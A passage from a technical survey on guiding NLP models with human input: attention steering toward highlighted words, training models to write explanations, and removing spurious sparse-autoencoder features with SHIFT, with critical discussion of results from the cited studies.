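Herrewijnen and colleagues also checked reliance with SHAP, an attribution method that hides different combinations of words and averages the effect on the output. Higher plausibility for attention did not come with higher plausibility for SHAP. For example, when they trained DeBERTa on all of SST with squared error, highlights raised attention's plausibility from 53% to 72%, but SHAP's stayed at 57%, the same as with random words.

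### Steering as noise

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that steering hinders overfitting by adding noise to training. A large network can memorise a few hundred labelled texts, and a second objective that has little to do with the labels may make memorising them harder.

To test this, they shuffled the labels among the training texts. A shuffled label has no connection with its text, so a model can reduce its training loss only by memorising each text's label. With two equally common labels, a model that has memorised nothing does best by giving each a probability of one half, which results in a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

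Unsteered BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps, and unsteered DeBERTa after about 70. The steered models did not converge over the same period, and their loss curves looked much the same whether steering used highlights or random words.

The experiment is good evidence that steering slows memorisation whichever words it favours. It is weaker evidence that slower memorisation caused the gains on real labels, because anything that slowed all learning would produce similar curves. Adding a penalty is also not enough by itself to produce the gains. When the researchers steered attention toward an even spread over the whole text, BERT performed about as well on ordinary data as it did without steering.

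The noise account may also explain why shuffled targets lowered accuracy in Stacey and colleagues' NLI experiment. With about 550,000 training pairs, overfitting is less of a problem, so the harm from attending to the wrong words may outweigh any benefit from noise.

General regularization does not distinguish causal features from spurious ones. In Bombari and Mondelli's linear model, a ridge penalty even increased reliance on the spurious feature. If steering a model toward highlighted words acted only as noise, highlights should protect it from a shortcut no better than random words do.

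### A planted punctuation cue

Herrewijnen and colleagues built such a shortcut into 500 film reviews. They changed every full stop and question mark to an exclamation mark in some of the positive reviews, and every full stop and exclamation mark to a question mark in some of the negative ones. They altered 25%, 50% or 75% of the training reviews this way, leaving the sentiment of the words the same.

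They then tested the models on reviews with the same cue as in training, on a flipped set in which positive reviews had question marks and negative ones had exclamation marks, and on unmodified reviews. The table gives F1 on the flipped and unmodified sets, using squared error for BERT and absolute error for DeBERTa. Every model in the table scored at least .95 on the first set.

| Model and steering | 25% altered, flipped | 25%, unmodified | 50%, flipped | 50%, unmodified | 75%, flipped | 75%, unmodified |
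|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, none | .07 | .89 | .00 | .83 | .00 | .55 |
| BERT, random words | .09 | .86 | .00 | .80 | .00 | .57 |
| BERT, highlights | .27 | .90 | .07 | .86 | .01 | .83 |
| DeBERTa, none | .51 | .89 | .16 | .90 | .05 | .88 |
| DeBERTa, random words | .52 | .94 | .21 | .94 | .20 | .93 |
| DeBERTa, highlights | .73 | .89 | .30 | .95 | .37 | .94 |

Here the choice of words mattered. When 75% of the training reviews contained the cue, unsteered BERT performed close to chance on unmodified reviews. Steering with random words barely helped, while steering with highlights raised F1 to .83. The random words never included exclamation or question marks, so both kinds of steering directed attention away from the cue. The highlights' advantage must come from the words they directed attention toward.

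BERT still failed almost completely on the flipped set. Even its best score there, .27 with 25% of the reviews altered, is well below the .50 or so expected from guessing. The highlights probably taught BERT to use opinion words, a causal feature, but it continued to give more weight to punctuation, a spurious one. If so, opinion words can determine the label in an unmodified review, where the punctuation is naturally mixed, but punctuation overrides them in a flipped review, where every sentence ends with a mark associated with the wrong label.

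Highlights also beat random words on unmodified reviews when the loss was KL divergence or absolute error instead of squared error. At 75%, BERT scored .82 with highlights and .62 with random words under KL divergence, and .78 and .43 under absolute error. Under order loss, the scores were about the same, at .76 with highlights and .77 with random words.

DeBERTa relied on the cue less from the start, perhaps because it was a stronger model. Under absolute error, highlights gave the best flipped score at every level, but these scores varied widely between runs. Based on the published standard deviations, the largest gap between highlights and random words is little more than one standard error. Under squared error, highlights and random words have identical scores in every column, including the plausibility of attention and SHAP, so the match looks more like a copying error than a real result.

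BERT's published standard deviations also warrant caution. The one for its flipped score of .27 is zero, which three independent runs would rarely produce.

With half the training reviews altered, steering more strongly with highlights (raising λ) improved both models' flipped scores. Tuning λ on reviews with the training cue would not reveal this improvement, because unsteered BERT already scored 1.00 on them.

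The experiment used only 500 training reviews, three seeds and one artificial cue. That cue, punctuation, also made the test easier, since people seldom highlight it as a reason for a label. Negation in NLI would be a harder test because annotators have good reason to highlight it. Steering a model toward highlights could then increase its reliance on the shortcut. Katakkar and colleagues' findings on word overlap also suggest this risk.

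### The same question in image models

Researchers had already used random controls in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. Such a model can often guess the answer from the question alone. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examined two methods that steer a model toward the relevant parts of a picture. For each type of question, the common answers in the test data differed from those in the training data. The two methods raised accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2% and 49.1%, but steering toward random regions gave 48.1% and 49.1%. Training accuracy fell from 84% to between 70% and 76%. A penalty that pushed the scores of all answers toward zero, without any human annotation, reached 48.9%. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation that made the models forget which answers usually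 went with which questions.

Later work found cases where the content of the annotations did matter. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) combined a penalty on gradients with requirements that the model answer correctly when given only the important regions and be uncertain when given only the others. On computer-generated scenes, this raised out-of-domain accuracy from 36.8% to 43.8%, while the same training with random regions lowered it to 33.3%. A model is unlikely to satisfy requirements like these by rearranging one layer's attention, because they test what it does when information is missing.

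Ying and colleagues also found that individual predictions were more likely to be correct when their attribution scores matched human annotations more closely, but only where the scores were faithful. Where they were unfaithful, the match had essentially no relationship with accuracy. This could explain why a large rise in the plausibility of final-layer attention predicts so little. The finding is only a correlation, however, and a model that answers correctly may have more plausible scores for other reasons.

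The test data can also hide a benefit. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) points out that the image representations in these experiments often lack the information needed to answer the question. After correcting this, Reich and Schultz found that steering methods could be much more effective. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) found that training on medical images with regions marked by experts improved generalisation under distribution shift, but the improvement did not correspond closely to how well the models' attributions matched those regions.

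### When highlights add information

The two text studies largely agree that, on ordinary sentiment data, steering attention changes attention much more than it changes other measures of reliance, and that any gain in accuracy does not require the model to use the highlighted words more. The noise account could also explain Ferreira and colleagues' finding that fewer steered runs generalised badly. The account may not hold for every model, since Kamp and colleagues found that steering did not reliably make predictions more consistent across seeds.

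The studies tested different situations, so their findings on whether highlights can change what a model uses may not conflict. Ferreira and colleagues' unsteered models already scored 94.4% on both SST and Yelp, so they must have been using opinion words or something that worked equally well. The highlights could add little to what those models had learned from the labels. In the reviews with planted punctuation, the punctuation predicted the label perfectly wherever it appeared, so BERT could predict those labels without learning the opinion words. In that case, the highlights supplied information that the labels did not.

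Steering may sometimes have a deeper effect, even though the model can satisfy the penalty in the last layer. When attention moves to the position of "dull", the classifier receives the vector at that position. Early in training, this vector may still mostly describe the word "dull", and learning from it could help when the labels mainly reward a shortcut. Neither study tested this explanation.

Attribution methods can also miss a change in behaviour. With 75% of the reviews altered, steering BERT toward highlights using squared error raised F1 on unmodified reviews by 28 points, but SHAP's plausibility rose only from 54% to 55%. Unchanged attribution scores therefore don't prove that a model uses the same words as before. Ferreira and colleagues' evidence is stronger than a single SHAP comparison because they used several attribution methods, and the scores did change when the limit on rollout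 forced a change in the model.

A more direct test would apply the limit on rollout to reviews with the planted cue. If BERT's score on the flipped set then rose well above zero, and random words under the same limit did not have this effect, the gain would be hard to explain as noise.

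## Training models to write explanations

Highlights only mark the important words in a text, while a written explanation can include the facts that connect them, such as that a dog can't swim and sleep at the same time. In self-rationalisation, researchers fine-tune a language model on both labels and human explanations so that it produces a label and a free-text explanation for each new text.

### Why shortcuts work less well for explanations

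Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, collected the explanations for SNLI and tested whether a model could write them by using a shortcut. They trained one network to predict the label and another to write the explanation, both from the hypothesis alone. On the same 100 test pairs, the first network got 66 labels right and the second got about 7 explanations right. The label shortcut also works for newer models. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, ELECTRA-Small reached 61.6% accuracy from the hypothesis alone and 89.4% with both sentences.

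Writing a correct sentence is harder than choosing one of three labels, which explains part of the gap between 66 correct labels and 7 correct explanations. A network that read both sentences chose the correct label for 80 of the 100 pairs but gave a correct explanation for only about 28. Hiding the premise reduced the number of correct labels by less than a fifth and the number of correct explanations by about three quarters.

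Camburu and colleagues trained this network on a weighted sum of two losses:

L = α · L_label + (1 − α) · L_explanation

The explanation loss is the sum of −ln P over the words of the human explanation, where P is the probability the model gives each word. If a shortcut already lets the model give the correct label a probability of 0.99, the label loss is 0.01, and learning more about the label can barely reduce it. But if the model gives each word of a 12-word explanation a probability of 0.3, the explanation loss is 14.4. Training therefore keeps pushing the model toward information that helps it predict those words, such as the fact that a person holding a stick is not empty-handed. If the label and the explanation depend on the same internal layers, the model can use that information for the label too.

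However, a model can choose the label by a shortcut and then write an explanation to suit it. Some explanations need little more than the label. About 11% of those that crowd workers first wrote resembled fixed templates, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", and Camburu and colleagues had workers replace them. The loss also rewards only imitating an annotator's words, whereas some later methods reward a judge model when its reasons match human ones.

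### The order of label and explanation

For an input x, a label y and an explanation e, the two possible orders correspond to two ways of splitting the same probability:

Label first: P(y | x) · P(e | x, y)

Explanation first: P(e | x) · P(y | x, e)

A model that writes the label before the explanation can't base the label on that explanation, so explanations can influence its labels only through training. If the model writes the explanation first, the label can depend on it, but the model can still use a shortcut in the input.

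Camburu and colleagues also tried a stricter version, in which one network writes an explanation and a separate network predicts the label from the explanation alone, much as select-then-classify models pass on only the selected words. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%, but 64.3% of explanations were correct, compared with 34.7% for the label-first network, counting only pairs that the label-first network labeled correctly. Besides writing the explanation first, the new network had an attention mechanism, without which 49.8% of explanations were correct, and the researchers had tuned it for explanations instead of labels.

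Hiding the input may not prevent shortcuts either. A network that read only the human explanations predicted the correct label 96.8% of the time. Good explanations should make the label clear, but their wording alone can also reveal it, since "implies" suggests entailment and "does not imply" suggests neutral. A network that chose "neutral" by a shortcut could convey that label just by writing "does not imply", like the selector that encoded sentiment in punctuation.

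### Natural shortcuts in small and large datasets

In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) trained more than 700 models, some with explanations and some without. (Alexis Ross is not the Ross who proposed the gradient penalty.) They used two sizes each of BART, T5 and GPT-2, with 140 to 774 million parameters. For NLI, they used between 1,000 and 100,000 SNLI pairs for training. The other task was answering five-choice commonsense questions, such as where to get a dog if you don't have one, with up to 7,598 training examples.

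The label came before the explanation because earlier work had found that this order worked better in fine-tuning. Each example appeared twice in the training data, once with only its label and once with both its label and explanation. Ross and colleagues found that this worked better than using only the explained versions. They averaged results over five runs for NLI and ten for the questions.

They tested the NLI models on HANS, on Kaushik and colleagues' counterfactual edits, and on SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. They also built easy and hard subsets of the ordinary test data. To do this, they looked for words that occurred with one label in the training data more often than chance (a z-statistic above 2). "Sleeping" and "nobody" were associated with contradiction, and "outdoors" with entailment. High word overlap was also associated with entailment, more strongly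 than any word was with a label. A test pair was easy if these cues pointed to its correct label and hard if they pointed to another label. They left out pairs with cues of both kinds, which left 76 easy pairs and 333 hard ones.

The table shows accuracy on the hard pairs after training on labels alone, and how much it changed when explanations were added. "Small" marks changes for which Ross and colleagues' chart gives no number.

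| Model | 1,000 pairs, labels only | Change | 50,000 pairs, labels only | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 56.9 | +1.4 | 76.9 | −2.3 |
| BART-large | 73.8 | +2.0 | 86.4 | small |
| T5-base | 67.4 | small | 81.1 | −2.6 |
| T5-large | 75.4 | −0.4 | 85.1 | small |
| GPT-2 medium | 47.6 | +3.6 | 73.2 | −1.4 |
| GPT-2 large | 50.5 | +3.6 | 76.9 | −2.0 |

Explanations helped BART and GPT-2 when data were scarce, but hurt four of the six models when trained on 50,000 pairs. These effects are small, since a difference of two points on 333 pairs is only about seven pairs. Adding labels helped far more. Going from 1,000 to 2,500 pairs without explanations raised every model's accuracy on the hard pairs by at least three points, which was more than it had gained from explanations.

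Results on the other tests were less uniform. On the counterfactual edits, explanations still helped BART-large slightly with 100,000 training pairs, while T5-base lost about a point with 10,000 or more. On HANS, GPT-2 large gained between 2.1 and 3.4 points at every training size, but T5-base lost between 2.2 and 4.6 points at every size up to 50,000. Most models scored close to 50% on HANS, as expected from guessing, so these changes are hard to interpret. The effects on HANS and on the edits were only weakly correlated across models and training sizes (0.27), so neither test can substitute for the other.

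Larger models generally benefited more, or suffered less, than smaller ones of the same family. Differences between families were less predictable. Ross and colleagues speculate that T5 behaved differently because of its pretraining.

On the commonsense questions, the gains on hard examples were mostly no larger than their standard errors. The exception was T5-base with 1,000 examples, which gained 3.7 points. Its accuracy on the whole test set also rose by 3.4 points, so it had improved at the task in general. Ross and colleagues suggest that the commonsense questions had fewer cues for explanations to correct. They found only 43 cue words, compared with 3,496 cues in SNLI. Some of the 43 may not be real cues, because chance alone would produce about that many if they had tested 1,900 words.

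### Does the content of the explanation matter?

Ross and colleagues shuffled explanations among the training pairs to test whether they help only by reducing overfitting in general. With 1,000 pairs, real explanations raised BART-large's accuracy on the counterfactual edits by 1.8 points, and shuffled ones lowered it by 2.1. On the hard pairs, the changes were +2.0 and −2.5 points. The content of the human guidance therefore mattered more here than when Herrewijnen and colleagues steered attention on ordinary sentiment data. On HANS, again an exception, T5-large lost 1.1 points with real explanations and gained 3.0 with shuffled ones.

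For the commonsense questions, annotators had written reasons the right answer was right, reasons the others were wrong, and a paragraph combining the two. With 1,000 examples, BART-large gained 2.2 points in-domain from reasons for the right answer, but lost 4.1 from reasons against the wrong ones and 2.3 from the combined paragraphs. Shortening the longer texts did not remove the losses. Ross and colleagues suggest that reasons for the right answer help most because they stay closest to its topic.

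They report a similar trend in three other models, but GPT-2 medium does not fit the trend well. Its accuracy rose with all three kinds of explanation, and the combined paragraphs helped it at least as much as reasons for the right answer did.

### Planted cues that predict the label perfectly

Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) used a different design in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues* and reached a more favourable conclusion. Their models wrote the explanation before the label, and their training sets contained a cue that always predicted the label.

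They planted the cue by selecting examples, without changing any text. For instance, to link long sentences with entailment, they chose 500 long pairs that were entailments and 500 short pairs that were not. The other general cues were a present-tense first verb, a plural first noun, and membership in one of two clusters that a program had formed by grouping similar texts. The 500 test examples were an ordinary sample in which the cue had little or no use.

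The four tasks were to choose the more sensible of two sentences, decide whether a claim is true, decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, and decide whether a social media post is offensive. The table shows how much training on data with the cue, instead of an ordinary sample, changed the accuracy of GPT-3 Davinci, which has 175 billion parameters. The first number in each cell is for training on labels alone and the second for training with explanations.

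| Cue | Sensible sentence | True claim | Entailment | Offensive post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −5.6 / −6.2 | −23.8 / −4.8 | −21.8 / −13.0 | −28.6 / −21.6 |
| Present tense | −3.4 / −2.6 | −9.6 / −4.8 | −15.6 / −2.6 | −0.4 / +2.4 |
| Plural noun | −0.2 / −1.0 | −12.0 / −7.8 | −22.6 / −3.8 | −5.0 / +5.6 |
| Text cluster | −11.4 / −5.8 | −15.0 / −6.4 | −21.0 / 0.0 | −8.4 / −3.2 |

Explanations helped most on claims and entailment. Davinci's predictions also correlated less with the cue, with the average correlation on entailment falling from 0.49 to 0.18. The benefit was small where Davinci had barely learned the cue from labels alone, as in most of the sensible-sentence results.

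A cue can also be so easy to learn that training with explanations barely reduces a model's reliance on it. Ludan and colleagues illustrate their method with a harmless post about a film, which includes a username. Davinci classifies the post as offensive after training on labels alone, but not after training with explanations. Over the whole test set, however, explanations reduced the correlation between predictions and the presence of a username only from 0.99 to 0.92, and accuracy fell from 42.6% to 38.3%.

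The next table shows accuracy averaged over the four tasks and four general cues. Each cell gives accuracy after training on an ordinary sample, accuracy after training on data with a cue, and the change in brackets. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Labels only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| BART-base, 0.1 billion | 68.7 → 55.4 (−13.3) | 47.8 → 49.2 (+1.4) |
| T5-base, 0.2 billion | 71.9 → 62.0 (−9.9) | 53.0 → 49.7 (−3.3) |
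| OPT, 1.3 billion | 79.1 → 61.7 (−17.4) | 73.7 → 62.2 (−11.5) |
| GPT-3 Ada, 2.7 billion | 79.7 → 56.0 (−23.7) | 66.5 → 57.8 (−8.7) |
| GPT-3 Babbage, 6.7 billion | 83.2 → 58.7 (−24.5) | 76.8 → 63.8 (−13.0) |
| GPT-3 Curie, 13 billion | 86.4 → 64.6 (−21.8) | 81.3 → 73.1 (−8.2) |
| GPT-3 Davinci, 175 billion | 88.0 → 75.2 (−12.8) | 86.2 → 81.5 (−4.7) |

Ludan and colleagues measure robustness by how much accuracy drops, and explanations reduced the drop for every model. But a model that has barely learned the task has little accuracy to lose. With explanations, BART-base and T5-base scored close to chance even without a planted cue, and with the cue they did worse than the same models trained on labels alone. Explanations clearly improved final accuracy only for the three largest models. Ludan and colleagues report the greatest gains for Davinci, but in these averages Curie gained more, 8.5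 points compared with 6.3.

The individual figures are uncertain because Ludan and colleagues don't report how much results vary between runs. They also list two accuracies for Davinci trained on entailment labels with the present-tense cue, 76.0% in one table and 85.8% in another.

### Explanations written by a machine

Most datasets have no human explanations, so Ludan and colleagues also had Davinci write them for the claims and entailment data. They gave it ten examples with human explanations, then another training example with its correct label, and asked it to explain that one. They added each new explanation to the pool from which they drew examples for the next request.

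Training on these explanations raised accuracy by 8.3 points on claims and 10.1 on entailment, compared with training on labels alone. Human explanations raised it by 10.0 and 13.1 points. Most of the benefit therefore did not require an annotator to explain every example, although people still supplied the labels and the first ten explanations.

Irrelevant explanations helped less. When Ludan and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from another example with the same label, Davinci gained 2.9 points on average, compared with 10.3 with the correct explanations. They suggest that even an irrelevant explanation may distract the model from the cue. But about three quarters of the gain disappeared, so it seems to matter that an explanation matches its text.

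### Why strong and weak cues give different verdicts

Ludan and colleagues also varied the strength of the text-cluster cue on the entailment task. They report strength as a correlation. The table instead shows the share of training examples where the cue and label agree, calculated by assuming that each is evenly split. It also shows Davinci's accuracy with 1,000 and 4,000 training examples.

| Cue agrees with label | 1,000, labels only | 1,000, explanations | 4,000, labels only | 4,000, explanations |
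|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 91.4 | 86.8 | 94.4 | 89.8 |
| 80% | 85.8 | 82.8 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| 90% | 84.2 | 87.0 | 88.4 | 89.8 |
| 95% | 81.0 | 86.8 | 83.2 | 91.0 |
| 100% | 61.4 | 79.8 | 58.8 | 87.6 |

Explanations lowered accuracy when the cue agreed with the label in 80% of examples or fewer, and raised it at 90% or more. Individual cues in SNLI are usually much weaker than that. For example, 52% of the original SNLI pairs that Joshi and He examined with a negation word in the hypothesis were contradictions. Ludan and colleagues' results suggest that explanations would help little at that strength, or do some harm, which is close to what Ross and colleagues found in their larger datasets.

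More training data also has opposite effects in the two settings. When a cue predicts the label perfectly, every new example reinforces it, and quadrupling the data slightly lowered the accuracy of the model trained on labels alone. The labels give the model no reason to prefer entailment over the cue, so explanations add information, as highlights did for reviews with planted punctuation. In natural data, many new examples contradict the cue. With labels alone, increasing the training data from 1,000 to 100,000 pairs narrowed BART-base's gap between easy and hard pairs from 25.4 points to 8.8. By then, explanations had less to add, and learning to write them may have taken capacity away from predicting the label.

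Natural cues also appear in the explanations, whereas annotators have no reason to mention sentence length or text clusters. Learning to write explanations could therefore strengthen a natural cue, such as the link between "sleeping" and contradiction, the same risk as with highlights on negation. Neither study tested this directly.

The two studies differed in other ways that could matter. Ross and colleagues put the label first, used much smaller models and kept a label-only copy of every example. With this setup, explanations reduced accuracy much less. With 1,000 ordinary SNLI pairs, they raised BART-base's in-domain accuracy by 0.2 points. In Ludan and colleagues' version of the task, with two labels and the explanation first, the same model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 46.2%. An experiment that planted cues of different strengths and tried both orders of label and explanation on the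 same models could separate these influences.

### Nineteen datasets from other sources

In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) tested self-explaining models on a much wider range of out-of-domain data. They fine-tuned T5-Large and OLMo-7B on either e-SNLI or e-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with explanations written by GPT-3. The models gave the label before the explanation. The 19 test sets covered NLI, fact-checking, and the detection of false statements in machine-written summaries.

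A few examples were often enough. T5 improved little after the first few examples per label, probably because its original training included NLI data. OLMo started badly but kept improving, and with 128 examples per label from e-FEVER it nearly matched the version trained on the full dataset.

The choice of training dataset mattered more than the method of selecting examples. With 128 examples per label, OLMo averaged an F1 of 63.2% after training on e-FEVER and 55.7% after training on e-SNLI. On HANS, it scored 65.9% and 51.7%, respectively. Better training explanations do not account for e-FEVER's advantage, since an automatic scorer rated e-SNLI's explanations much higher, at 0.67 compared with 0.39. The datasets also differ in subject and length, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of explanation quality. Removing poorly rated explanations from the training data, a more direct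 test, improved the explanations that the models wrote but had little effect on the labels they predicted.

Yang and colleagues also found that models that labeled more accurately tended to write better explanations. The scoring method accounts for part of this relationship, because the automatic scorer evaluated each explanation against the correct label, so a model that defended a wrong label well would still get a low score. The scorer's ratings correlated only moderately with human ratings, at 0.48.

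Human raters gave scores from 0 to 1 to a sample of explanations that accompanied correct labels. T5's explanations averaged 0.68 both when it was trained on 64 carefully selected examples per label from e-SNLI and when it was trained on the whole dataset. OLMo's averaged 0.64 when it was trained on 128 examples per label and 0.41 when it was trained on the whole dataset.

After training on the whole dataset, OLMo could give a correct label with an explanation that didn't support it. In one example, the premise described Guns N' Roses as an American hard rock band from Los Angeles, and the hypothesis was that they are an American hard rock band. OLMo correctly labelled the hypothesis as entailed, but its explanation was "Guns is hard to form a hard hard hard hard."

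Yang and colleagues did not train the same models on labels alone, so their results show how well self-explaining models generalize to new data, but not whether the explanations made the models more robust.

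## Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

A person can also guide a model after training by inspecting which features it relies on and switching off those that should not affect its answer. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) call their version Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT). They designed it for the hardest case for methods that learn from labels, where a spurious feature predicts the label in every training example.

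### Splitting activations into features

A person must understand a unit to judge whether it is relevant, and single neurons are often too hard to interpret. Marks and colleagues could not tell what one neuron that influenced their classifier contributed to its decision. The neuron was active at the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly on words with capital letters or digits.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that finds better units. It takes activations, the list of numbers that a network computes for a word at some point inside it, and rewrites them as a weighted sum:

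x = f₁(x)·v₁ + f₂(x)·v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Here x is the list of activations, each v is a fixed direction of length 1, and each f(x) measures how strongly that direction is present. The constant b is the same for every input, and ε(x) is the error, the part of x the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Researchers call each direction a feature. A feature in this sense is inside the network, although it often responds to a recognisable aspect of the text.

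Training minimises the size of the error plus a penalty on the total strength of the active features. Suppose that x has only two numbers, (1.2, 1.6), and that the autoencoder has three features: "nursing" at (1, 0), "academia" at (0, 1) and "women" at (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could reproduce x exactly with 1.2 of "nursing" and 1.6 of "academia", or with 2 of "women" alone. The penalty is lower for the second description because its total strength is 2 rather than 2.8. This pressure toward few active features tends to make the features understandable.

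Marks and colleagues trained their autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, using about 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text. Each autoencoder turned 512 activations into 32,768 features. The training used no labels, so a person has to name each feature by looking at the passages where it is most active and the words that become more or less likely when it is switched off.

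Machine learning researchers rated the interpretability of features and neurons on a scale from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen features averaged 52.8, and randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6. Among the 30 features and 30 neurons with the largest effects on the classifier described below, the features averaged 81.5 and the neurons 36.0.

### Estimating what each feature does

A feature's effect on a classifier is the change in the classifier's loss when the feature is set to zero and everything else runs as usual:

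effect = loss(x, feature set to 0) − loss(x)

If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 with the feature and 0.5 without it, the loss rises from 0.22 to 0.69, so the effect is 0.47.

Switching off tens of thousands of features one at a time would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate their effects from gradients. The simplest estimate multiplies the gradient of the loss with respect to a feature by the change in the feature's strength. This can be badly wrong when the feature is so strong that small changes in it no longer affect the loss. Suppose the loss falls by 1 as a feature's strength rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat, and the feature's strength in this text is 2. Switching the feature off would raise the loss by 1, but the estimate is zero because the gradient at 2 is zero.

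Averaging the gradient over ten strengths between zero and the actual value mostly solves this. In the example, the strengths are 0, 0.2, and so on up to 1.8. Five of them lie on the slope, where the gradient is −1, so the average gradient is −0.5. Multiplying this by the change of −2 gives the correct effect of 1. Marks and colleagues sum a feature's effects over all the words in a text, average these sums over the training examples, and keep the features whose average exceeds a threshold.

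### Professors and nurses

SHIFT then has four steps:

1. Train a classifier and find the features that its accuracy on the training data depends on.
2. Have a person inspect each of these features and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. If this has damaged performance, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still off.

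Marks and colleagues tested it on the task of telling professors from nurses using short professional biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier was a linear model trained on Pythia-70M's activations, averaged over each biography, while the language model itself stayed fixed.

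The first step found 67 features, many of which only detected gendered pronouns or names. One was active on words about women and made "husband" and "née" more likely. The researchers judged the features themselves and marked 55 as irrelevant, including this one. They kept the other 12, including one that was active on "RN" and "nurse".

The table shows accuracy on the balanced test data. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender (counting "nurse" as "woman"), so the ideal is 50%.

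| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 20 keywords | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features removed, chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

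The original classifier had mostly learned to detect gender. Removing the 55 features raised its worst-group accuracy from 24.4% to 76.0%, and retraining then raised it to 89.0%, within three points of a classifier trained on balanced data.

The keyword method also lets a person specify what matters. Its classifier receives only the similarity between a biography and each of 20 words that the researchers chose, such as "hospital" and "tenure". The method did fairly well, but not as well as SHIFT.

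For the second-to-last row, the researchers used gender labels on balanced data to find the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, intending this as an upper limit on what human judgement could achieve. Removing these features gave the same average accuracy as removing the ones a person chose, but the human choice was 13 points better for the worst group. A feature that contributes to gender predictions can also carry information about nursing, which a person may notice when reading the feature's examples but which a ranking by effect cannot show.

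The comparison with neurons is less informative than it looks because Marks and colleagues removed only 55 neurons. They used gender labels to choose which ones to remove, since hardly any neurons were interpretable enough to judge by hand. In their separate experiments on grammar, fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the model's behaviour, while accounting for half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Fifty-five neurons may therefore be too few to hold most of the gender information.

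### Where the missing information comes from

Training on the worst group's loss, as Sagawa and colleagues did, requires at least a few examples of each group. Here the training data contain only male professors and female nurses, so two of the four groups are empty, and reweighting can't show whether the labels refer to profession or gender. SHIFT gets that information from what the features mean. Marks and colleagues argue that an unintended signal is a problem because nobody meant the model to use it, regardless of how well it predicts the label. They also have in mind language models trained on human feedback, where good behaviour and behaviour that an overseer approves of may earn the same reward throughout training.

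SHIFT is described as usable without knowing the unintended signal in advance, but in this experiment the judges had built the gender cue into the data themselves. Gender is also unusually easy to recognise, because pronouns and first names reveal it. The test would be harder with a subtler cue and a judge who did not know what to look for.

Retraining on the biased data works only if the judge has removed nearly all of the gender information. If some remains, it still predicts every training label, and the classifier can learn to use it again.

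### What the autoencoder has to get right

SHIFT can only remove features that the autoencoder has found. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) names two properties that this removal depends on. The first is completeness, which means that a small set of features captures the whole concept. Without it, some gender information survives. The second is isolation, which means that different concepts use different features. If they share features, removing gender also damages information about profession.

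The sparsity penalty can make features incomplete. If a text mentions an actress, the features "actress" and "woman" both apply, but the penalty is lower for one active feature than for two. The autoencoder may therefore learn a "woman" feature that does not activate on "actress", because the narrower feature covers it. Karvonen and colleagues call this absorption, and say that a feature for words beginning with S might activate on 95% of such words and miss the rest for no obvious reason. A judge who sees only the passages where a feature is active would not notice the gap.

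The autoencoders also leave between 1% and 17% of the activations' variance unexplained, depending on the part of the model, and nobody can judge that remainder. The features themselves may partly reflect chance. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, cites findings that only about 30% of features recur when researchers retrain the same autoencoder from a different random start, and that random features match trained ones on several standard tests. Even if the features were perfect, the judge could only keep or remove each one. That suits gender here but not negation in NLI, which is a necessary but not sufficient feature.

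*Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) shows that this method depends heavily on how well the autoencoder's features cover the unwanted information. Muhamed and colleagues repeated the biography experiment with autoencoders cut down to their first 4,096 features. Worst-group accuracy was only 48.6%, and retraining raised it to 57.1%. After retraining, the classifier's answers matched gender 68.8% of the time, slightly more than before, as one would expect if some of the gender information remained.

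To fix this, they specialised the autoencoders. A search program started from five biographies and collected 8 million tokens of similar text, on which the autoencoders were trained further. For the cut-down version, worst-group accuracy rose from 48.6% to 78.8%, or to 88.5% with retraining. For the full-size version, it rose from 76.0% to 88.5% without retraining, but only from 89.0% to 89.5% with it.

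The full-size gain of 12.5 points may not fairly measure the effect of specialisation. Muhamed and colleagues used labelled balanced data, rather than a human judge, to rank features by their effect on gender predictions, and they chose how many to remove by profession accuracy on development data. Yet their figures for the ordinary autoencoders are identical to those Marks and colleagues obtained by human judgement. If they reused those figures, the ordinary and specialised results differ in how the features were chosen as well as in the autoencoders. The cut-down comparison does not have this problem.

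### Replacing the judge with a language model

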